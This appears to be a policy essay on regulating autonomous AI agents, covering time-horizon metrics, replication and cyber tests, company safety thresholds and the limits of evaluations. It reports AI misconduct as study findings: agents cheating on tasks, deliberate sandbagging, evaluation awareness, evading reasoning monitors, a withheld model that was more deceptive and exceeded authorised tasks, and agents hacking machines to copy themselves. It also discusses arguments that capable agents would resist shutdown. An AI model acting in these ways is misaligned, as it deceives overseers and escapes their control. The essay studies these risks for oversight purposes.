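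METR also treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. By that measure, the trading agent that places 4,000 orders a day is repeating a very short task. No time-horizon threshold would flag it, however long it ran, so such a threshold can't replace a limit on unsupervised actions.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance at every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a given task ended the same way, compared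 with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

This affects how much a criminal gains by trying again. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 88% of the time. If the tasks divide into thirds as they did for GPT-5, and only attempts in the mixed third have that 50% chance, the figure drops to 63%. But a criminal who finds a fraud that the agent always completes can repeat it as often as they like, and the horizon doesn't show which frauds those are.

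The human times come from people who are new to the task. When METR used some of its own programming work as test tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that METR rates at 40 hours might therefore take someone who knows the system between two and eight hours. This is a good reason not to treat a 40-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for a week. The difference matters less for breaking into computer systems, because attackers don't know the system either.

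### From an hour to a working week

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Over that period the longest horizon doubled about every 207 days.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). On the new set, horizons since 2023 had doubled every 131 days, compared with 165 on the old one. Estimates for individual models changed much more. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because the tasks had changed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two sets share 155 tasks, so they can't serve as independent checks on each other.

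The new set also soon became too easy to measure the best models reliably, because they failed too few of its tasks. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her guess already looked much too conservative. In May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

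METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling about every 3.6 months. The best model's horizon was 59 minutes in March 2025 and reached 40 hours 20 months later. That is 5.3 doublings of a little under four months each, which is about the same pace.

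### Judgment and everyday work

The new tasks also include some that a program can't mark. In one, METR asked models to design evaluations that it could use in its own research, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". But METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how fast models will improve at them. Judgment matters a lot in research, which METR examined separately in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

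The original tasks probably overstate the models' abilities. Developers have made much of their recent progress in programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer. METR chose automatically scored tasks for convenience, and so tested models on the kind of work they are trained on most.

Figures from inside the laboratories are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as summarized in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), reports that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

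*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the gap much higher. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. Naam, an author and investor, calculated the extrapolated horizons by converting scores on Epoch AI's index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Real assignments can also be badly described or impossible, and failing an impossible task still counts as a failure.

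OpenAI's two figures are consistent with each other if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at 16 minutes and 46% of the time at three hours has a slope of about 0.44, less than half the slope in the 40-hour example. Everyday work seems to contain many short tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password or an unclear instruction.

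I would not put the whole gap down to Naam's method, though.

 

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual assignments at Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks of the same length, where feedback is poor or the agent must search for information. Researchers disagree more about the trend. Naam thinks the gap between the chart and real work is widening, while Kwa and colleagues saw agents improve at about the same rate on messy tasks as on tidy ones.

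This matters more to a regulator for some harms than for others. To carry out a long fraud, an agent has to persuade strangers and notice when one becomes suspicious, so a time horizon measured on software tasks probably overstates what it can do there. Breaking into a computer is closer to METR's tasks, because the agent either gets in or it doesn't.

### How firm the hours are

METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated how long the others would take them. Most human times in the November set are also estimates. Timing people on very long tasks is expensive. Four attempts at each of twenty 160-hour tasks would take 12,800 hours of professional work, about five times the total for the original study.

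*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much errors in the human times could matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down, so a measured 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92. METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, and accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the trend. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but the public data aren't enough to tell whether it did.

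Even with accurate human times, METR's method would have a problem, because it assumes that each doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how human time relates to difficulty for AI. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models, and that difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did.

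Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch near 40 hours. If 25-hour and 100-hour tasks are equally hard, a trivial upgrade could move a model from well below the threshold to far above it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they find that the time a task takes humans predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks overall. But METR found little connection between the two in video understanding, so a 40-hour threshold would mean very little there.

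The measure is easy to influence because it relies on a small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original set, when the best models' horizons fell in that range. A company that wants good publicity could raise its model's score by training on similar tasks. If the law applied stricter rules above a certain score, a company might prefer a low one, and failing a handful of long tasks would be enough to get it.

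Agents also sometimes succeed by cheating. An agent told to make a program run faster might, for instance, alter the clock that times it. METR searches for such cheating with language models and keywords, then has several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense for measuring skill, but it lowers the agent's measured time horizon even though the cheating itself is worrying. A regulator should therefore ask for the number of cheats separately.

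### What a 40-hour rule would need to specify

Suppose METR's method gives a new agent a 50% horizon of 46 hours, meaning it is estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The 95% interval runs from 20 to 115 hours, and the agent's 80% horizon is 9 hours. Whether the agent has passed a 40-hour threshold depends on how the rule is worded. It has if the rule uses the central estimate of the 50% horizon, but not if the rule uses the 80% horizon or requires the whole interval to be above 40 hours.

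| Wording of the rule | Figure for this agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, best estimate | 46 hours | Trigger met |
| 50% horizon, lower end of the interval | 20 hours | Not met |
| 50% horizon, upper end of the interval | 115 hours | Trigger met |
| 80% horizon, best estimate | 9 hours | Not met |
| 50% horizon, timed on people who know the system | 3 to 9 hours | Not met |

50% is the better reliability level for a trigger that leads to further testing. Someone who uses an agent to commit fraud can tolerate many failures, and 80% horizons are too short to give much warning. An 80% horizon would suit decisions such as whether a hospital can rely on an agent.

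The choice of confidence bound matters even more. If stricter rules apply only when the lower end of the interval reaches 40 hours, a provider benefits from a poor test with few long tasks, because a wide interval keeps its agent in the lighter tier. Using the upper end instead gives the provider a reason to narrow the interval. A provider who thought its agent had been flagged unfairly could pay for more tasks. In January, METR's larger task set cut the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times. But an upper-bound rule also produces more false alarms. It would have flagged Claude Opus 4.6, whose best estimate was only 12 hours. False alarms are tolerable if they lead to another test, but much less so if they lead to a ban.

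The rule also has to specify the task set and the test conditions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's 50% horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes when it can't write out its reasoning before answering. The tasks were different from METR's, so the comparison with a working week is loose, but the difference is very large. The scaffold can change the result too, so the regulator should require the strongest one reasonably available and allow enough computing time that the agent doesn't fail merely because it runs out.

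One sensible budget for each attempt is what a professional would charge for the same work, since a customer would pay up to that amount. At $100 an hour, that is $4,000 for a 40-hour task. Six attempts at each of 30 such tasks could cost up to $720,000. A small start-up could hardly afford this, so it would make sense to test the underlying model once, in a standard scaffold, and let every company that builds on it use the result. METR can't do this testing for everyone, because each evaluation takes at least a week or two, and it skips some important models.

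A workable rule might require further tests when the upper end of the 95% interval for an agent's 50% horizon reaches 40 hours. The regulator would keep the tasks secret, publish how it timed people on them, and specify the scaffold and the budget. Human reviewers would check suspicious successes. Without these details, which would fit on a page, two competent laboratories could test the same agent and disagree about whether it complied with the law.

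### How much warning the trend gives

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time before an agent reaches a threshold is

warning time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

Going from 8 hours to 40 is a fivefold increase, or 2.32 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the increase takes about 8.4 months. At the original study's pace of one doubling every 207 days, it would take almost 16 months.

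An error of 10% in the doubling time changes the 8.4 months by less than one month. An error in the horizon matters more. If human times are off by a factor of 2.3 and the agent's true horizon is 18 hours, only four months remain before it reaches the 40-hour threshold. A regulator can avoid this problem by defining the threshold as a score on one fixed set of tasks, so that the same error affects both the agent and the threshold. But "40 hours" would then be only a label for a score, and the measure would lose the plain meaning that made it attractive.

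Models also don't improve smoothly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's best estimate rose from about 5 hours to about 12. Steady growth at the current pace would have given about 8. A regulator with a 10-hour threshold would have seen one model well below it and the next already above it. Developers have stronger models in-house than the ones outsiders can test, so regulators get even less warning.

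The most capable models have already reached the 40-hour mark. Forecasts of when models will reach it now apply to cheaper models and ones anyone can download, which follow some months behind. The next milestone for the most capable models is a month of work, about 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated in 2025 that AI would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the current pace, going from 40 hours to 167 would take a little over seven months, putting the date in mid-2027. If that pace held for the two years a legislature might need to pass a law, horizons would grow about a hundredfold. It is therefore better to set the number of hours in a schedule that the regulator can revise than in the law itself.

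## Testing for abilities that would justify stricter rules

A 40-hour time horizon means that an agent can often finish a week's work, but it doesn't measure whether that work is dangerous. One agent with that horizon might reconcile a company's accounts, while another might break into the company's network. Testers therefore also give agents tasks modelled on particular harms, concentrating on three abilities. An agent that can obtain computers and copy itself is hard to switch off. One that can carry out a long intrusion can get past other people's defences, and one that can do AI research could help produce new models faster than anyone can test them.

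### Obtaining resources and copying itself

To run somewhere new, an agent has to get hold of a computer, move the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces) onto it along with the scaffold and instructions, and start the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, measures separate skills that copying would require, such as obtaining computing power independently. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model, and it keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret.

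The success rate on replication tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but AISI observed this improvement only in controlled, simplified environments. AISI gives no pass mark, and a 60% success rate on separate tasks does not mean a 60% chance of escape. An agent that had to complete five such tasks in a row, with an independent 60% chance at each, would succeed about 8% of the time. A single step that the agent cannot do reliably can also keep its overall chance of success low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), models could not reliably pass the identity checks that guard access to cloud computing.

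An agent that breaks into a computer doesn't need to pass an identity check to use it. In May 2026, the Palisade Research paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested hacking and self-replication together. The agent had to break into a machine with a security flaw, transfer the prompts, weights and scaffold, and get the copy running. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B each succeeded in 33%.

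The lower figure may be the more worrying one. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on servers it controls, so a Claude agent would first have to steal them, whereas anyone can download Qwen's. A success rate of one third is also plenty for something that multiplies. If each copy tries *k* machines and succeeds at each with probability *p*, it produces on average

*R* = *kp*

new copies, and their number grows when *R* is above 1. At 33%, four attempts per copy are enough. Real machines are harder targets, because many owners fix known flaws and some would notice a stranger moving a very large file. But the formula shows why a 50% pass mark, which is conventional for time horizons, has no special meaning here.

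An agent may be able to copy itself without ever trying to. By late 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary work, in which the agent has to keep a computing service running while an automated process periodically shuts parts of it down. Copying itself is one way to do the job, and a business agent that runs for weeks might well face the same choice.

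Researchers still have little good evidence on either question. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight worrying properties. They rated the evidence on replication "speculative", their lowest grade, because the only two studies pointed in opposite directions. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the more recent 81% result. They also found that none of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for predicting what a model would do outside the laboratory.

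### Multi-step cyber operations

The simplest cyber test is a "capture the flag" exercise. Testers hide a short piece of text in a system with a deliberate flaw, and the agent passes if it retrieves the text. A program can mark thousands of these exercises. A cyber range is more demanding because it simulates a whole network, and the agent has to use each machine it enters to reach the next one. This is closer to a real intrusion, where breaking into the first machine may be easier than moving through the rest of the network.

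The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. By late 2025, models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and one model had completed tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. AISI also applied METR's method and found that the 50% time horizon on cyber tasks rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI has since reported that the horizon doubles every few months and that the doubling has sped up.

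None of these scores is a legal or company threshold. OpenAI has a threshold for cyber operations, which it calls Critical. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

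On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability in an upcoming model, Astra. It had only preliminary test results and expert opinion, but this standard did not require proof, so OpenAI acted earlier than a regulator that waited for proof would have. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model for risky actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

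The wording is still open to dispute. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought this crossed the Critical threshold unless OpenAI could explain why not. Another person Fortune consulted thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Both readings are reasonable because "many" and "hardened" have no agreed meaning. A regulator could avoid the dispute by naming, say, twenty fully updated products and setting the threshold at finding new flaws in any three of them within a fixed budget.

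### Automating AI research

A test of an agent's ability to do AI research could give it a small research problem and compare its result with a person's. AISI uses simplified tasks of this kind, but they miss much of what a laboratory does, because most research involves choosing the problem and deciding which results to believe. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) instead defines two thresholds by the effect agents have on AI development. The definitions came from a two-day workshop of 20 experts.

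Clymer and colleagues say a company reaches Threshold One when agents automate most of its research and engineering, which they define as the point where losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of the software engineers and researchers. The indicators are how much code agents write, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them.

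Agents reach Threshold Two if they could, within about a year, advance AI to the point where it could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do so with "little" computing power and help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. As indicators, Clymer and colleagues suggest the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much agents help employees, and the rate of improvement on tests of dangerous abilities. They propose no specific metric because they doubt that anyone can predict such a change from one. Their limit on computing power is 100 times what leading developers use for training, so "little" is an odd description. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would be 10²⁸ FLOP.

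Threshold One is easier to apply. Suppose agents multiply each researcher's useful work by *u*. Losing the agents would remove a share 1 − 1/*u* of the laboratory's work, and laying off half the staff would remove about half, so the company crosses the threshold when *u* exceeds 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff informally estimate their *u* at about 12. Even if that is a fivefold exaggeration, *u* would be about 2.4, and Anthropic would have crossed Threshold One.

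Such self-reports are weak evidence, though. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. Counting code can also overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said the productivity gain was almost certainly smaller.

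Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". A regulator could still use Threshold One as a reason to inspect a company, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty because no company will lay off half its researchers to test whether it has met the threshold.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a threshold for automated AI research into their safety policies. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial reason.

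The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* classifies a model as High if it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant would have in 2024. It classifies a model as Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and can sustain that pace for months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise distinguishes substantially accelerating AI progress from fully automating a research team at comparable cost.

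| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Replaces all researchers at up to 5 times the cost, or doubles the pace of progress | High: a mid-career assistant for everyone. Critical: a superhuman researcher, or a fivefold speed-up | Substantial acceleration, or full automation of any research team |
| Test | No fixed test; the company weighs trends and other evidence | Capability tests and expert judgment | Early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches the level |
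| Consequence | Planned security, logging and alignment work; outside review if the company redacts its risk report heavily | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| Who judges | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal advisory group recommends, leadership decides | Internal governance bodies |

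None of these versions treats the ability to self-replicate as a separate threshold. An agent that scored 100% on RepliBench would not automatically trigger anything, although the companies could consider the result when assessing other risks.

The consequences also differ in how binding they are. OpenAI's framework makes safeguards a condition of continuing. Anthropic lists the safeguards that the whole industry should adopt, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor. Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone may leave development to careless ones. This is a serious argument, and it also supports regulation, since a law could bind the competitors too.

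All three companies judge their own models. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cyber operations and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement. This gap is strange because a company has more to lose by halting its own research than by filtering questions about viruses.

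Anthropic's condition about pace is the most precise of the three, but it is met late. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful, so progress equals a 9-fold increase in compute. Anthropic counts the pace as doubled when two such years of progress happen in one, which equals an 81-fold increase. If compute still only triples, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year.

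Cotra estimates that tripling research output takes nine times the labour if researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, because output then grows with the square root of labour. With less demanding assumptions, it takes about four times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find the faster a laboratory uses them up, so Cotra guesses that agents would now have to multiply labour about tenfold to sustain a doubled pace. By that estimate, a company would pass Threshold One long before it met Anthropic's condition.

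### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders cannot measure how fast a laboratory is improving its models by testing its released products, so METR tried inspecting a laboratory instead. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

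METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

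Unreleased models affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that one unusually good model explains the change.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. That would satisfy Anthropic's policy, which requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable in substantial part to automation, but not a rule that required AI to double the pace by itself.

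Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is therefore in dispute. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version that METR read put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's interval is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording sounded much more certain than the evidence justified.

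METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

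The assessment's main weakness is that readers can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern if the danger is the speed of development. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions might lose it access in future.

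Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Still, its eleven weeks of inspection produced a better estimate than any outside test could have, and a regulator with a legal right to the unredacted report would have learned more than the public did.

### A release stopped by internal tests

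OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare case in which test results kept a finished model off the market. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had cancelled the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

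Unlike RepliBench and the cyber exercises, which measure ability, these tests measured conduct. Conduct matters more when an agent works unattended, because an owner who checks in once a day relies on it to stay within its instructions between checks. The shelving suggests that OpenAI was serious when it said in August that it would require stronger evidence of good conduct throughout training.

No law required OpenAI to cancel the release. The company wrote the tests, set the pass mark and applied it. Outsiders don't know how far below the mark the model fell, so they can't tell whether a competitor would have released it, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard under more commercial pressure. Cancelling the release also doesn't settle whether employees may use the model internally, where it could still affect AI research. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

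### How a test result can be wrong

The most common error is probably weak elicitation, where testers fail to bring out what a model can do. AISI compared models in a very basic scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built on them. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%. Historically, the newest model in a basic scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. A regulator that tests with a basic scaffold may therefore underestimate the current risk. AISI acknowledges that its own results may understate models' maximum capabilities.

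Leaked tasks raise the score instead. Suppose an agent can really do 40% of the tasks in a set of 100, but it saw the answers to 20 of them in training. It gets those 20 right along with 32 of the other 80, and scores 52%. If stricter rules apply from 50%, the agent falls under them because it memorized answers. Testers can check for this by writing new tasks and comparing scores on the old and the new, though each new task can take a person a week to write.

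A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in another article, reports more signs of this evaluation awareness than before. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Uuk and colleagues had found that the evidence leaned slightly against models having this kind of situational awareness. But many of the tests they reviewed could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text, and the models tested are now well over a year old.

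Evaluation awareness most directly undermines tests of how an agent behaves. An agent that knows it is being tested may leave alone money it would otherwise take, so the inspector learns little about what it does at other times. Tests of ability are less affected, because an agent that copies itself in a test has shown that it can, whether or not it believed it was being tested.

A failed ability test is less reliable than a passed one, because the agent might have failed on purpose. AISI found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", when told to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. A provider that wants to stay in the lighter tier could tell its model to sandbag. Testers can look for suspicious gaps, such as a model that completes 90% of ordinary network repairs but only 20% of intrusions that need the same skills. Training a model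 to refuse harmful requests could produce a similar gap, so testers need a version without that training. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent has a dangerous ability, and that the test detects the ability in 90% of the agents that have it. If the agent fails the test, the chance that it has the ability drops to 2.4%. Now suppose that 30% of dangerous agents would fail deliberately and that the test catches none of these. The test then detects only 63% of dangerous agents, and the chance after a failed test is 8.5%, more than three times as high. A regulator that treats every failure as proof of safety will therefore make its most serious mistakes about the agents that are best able to deceive it.

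### The argument that some agents can't be tested safely

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell follow this problem to its logical conclusion in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*. They focus on what they call long-term planning agents, which choose plans based on how well they expect each one to serve a goal over a long period. The clearest example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible.

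People can withhold such an agent's reward or switch it off, so a sufficiently capable agent would have a reason to stop them. To find out whether it would act on that reason, testers have to give it an opportunity. If the opportunity is real, the test is unsafe because the agent may take it and cause a disaster. If the opportunity is fake, the test is uninformative because a capable agent may notice and behave well until it gets a real one.

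Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Because tests can't identify these agents, regulators would infer dangerous ability from the resources used to train them. Developers would have to report those resources, and governments would control access to them. Less capable agents could remain legal, as could AI systems that don't plan over long periods.

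The recent break-ins during security tests support half of the dilemma, since they showed that a test can be unsafe even when the developer believes it is sealed. Uuk and colleagues partly accept the other half, suggesting that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under fully realistic conditions. But they conclude that governments should invest in better tests and in monitoring after release, and they regard the current evidence for loss of control as weak rather than negative.

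Present agents may not fit the description. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, and their reinforcement learning rewards them for finishing tasks that last minutes or hours, so they may not pursue rewards that are a year away. This is a good reason not to apply the ban to today's agents automatically, but it gets weaker as developers move toward training on longer tasks.

The dilemma also applies less to tests of ability. Testers can use a network with no outside connection to learn whether an agent is able to break in, without finding out whether it would try to elsewhere. If the agent passes, the regulator has grounds to apply stricter rules. If it fails, the dilemma returns, because a capable planner could fail deliberately.

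Anthropic's policy suggests that a safety argument need not rest on tests alone. A developer can also limit what its agents can reach, review their code and monitor what they do, so that a hostile agent would have trouble causing irreversible harm. This approach could work while people and weaker models can still follow what the agent is doing, but the policy itself warns that AI systems at the highest levels might manipulate the evidence. Cohen and colleagues would presumably reply that their argument concerns agents capable enough to defeat those measures.

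The hardest question for the ban is what numerical threshold should define "sufficiently capable". Training resources are a poor guide to ability, as Kaplan's compute figures for Claude showed. A threshold low enough to be safe would outlaw many useful agents, while a higher one would miss dangerous agents that better algorithms had made possible with fewer resources. A regulator might instead prohibit further work on an agent once testing it has visibly stopped working. Signs of this could include the agent getting out of a sealed test environment or behaving differently when testers convince it that nobody is watching.

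## When new tools, permissions or purposes change a system's tier

A test result applies to an agent with particular tools, settings and instructions, and its owner can change all of these soon after the test. An agent that passed its tests could therefore become much more dangerous even if its underlying model stays the same.

### How an agent grows without retraining

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) ranks agents by what they can affect. At level 1, an agent only reasons about text it is given. At level 2 it has safe local tools, and at level 3 it can read outside sources but not change them. Level 4 adds changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, and level 5 adds changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

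Adding a payment account takes a read-only agent from level 3 to level 5. A browser is harder to classify, because reading a page is level 3 but pressing "submit" on the same page may be level 5. A form that records only whether an agent has web access would not distinguish the two uses.

How much a new tool matters also depends on how closely people supervise the agent. When people check less of an agent's work, they correct fewer of its errors, so Safin and Balta argue that the agent should have less power to do lasting damage. An agent that scans new legislation day and night can safely run unattended if it can't alter any records, and an agent with irreversible powers can be acceptable if a person triggers each step. The danger is that a company starts with one of these arrangements and gradually ends up with an unattended agent that has irreversible powers. For example, it might give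 a closely supervised agent a payment account, which seems harmless, then drop the approvals six months later because the agent has behaved well. The agent would then be spending money unattended, under an arrangement nobody has assessed.

Better memory can have a similar effect. An agent that forgets its plan after an hour can't carry out a three-week fraud, but one that keeps good notes might. A company may also replace the underlying model, sometimes because the developer has retired the old one.

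Users can widen an agent's purpose without changing any settings. A shop's support agent usually runs on a general-purpose model with instructions to discuss only the shop, so a customer who gets around those instructions can have it write software or letters to strangers. The euro-futures trading agent from the earlier comparison runs on a small model without such additional abilities, so it would stay narrow even if someone deleted its instructions.

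### When agents are joined

Connecting two agents can create abilities that neither had alone. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company, while another can send email but has no access to the records. If they can message each other, the pair can leak the records. A regulator should therefore assess connected agents as one system that has all of their tools.

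This is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. In the last two settings, failures can come from interactions that no single organisation can control.

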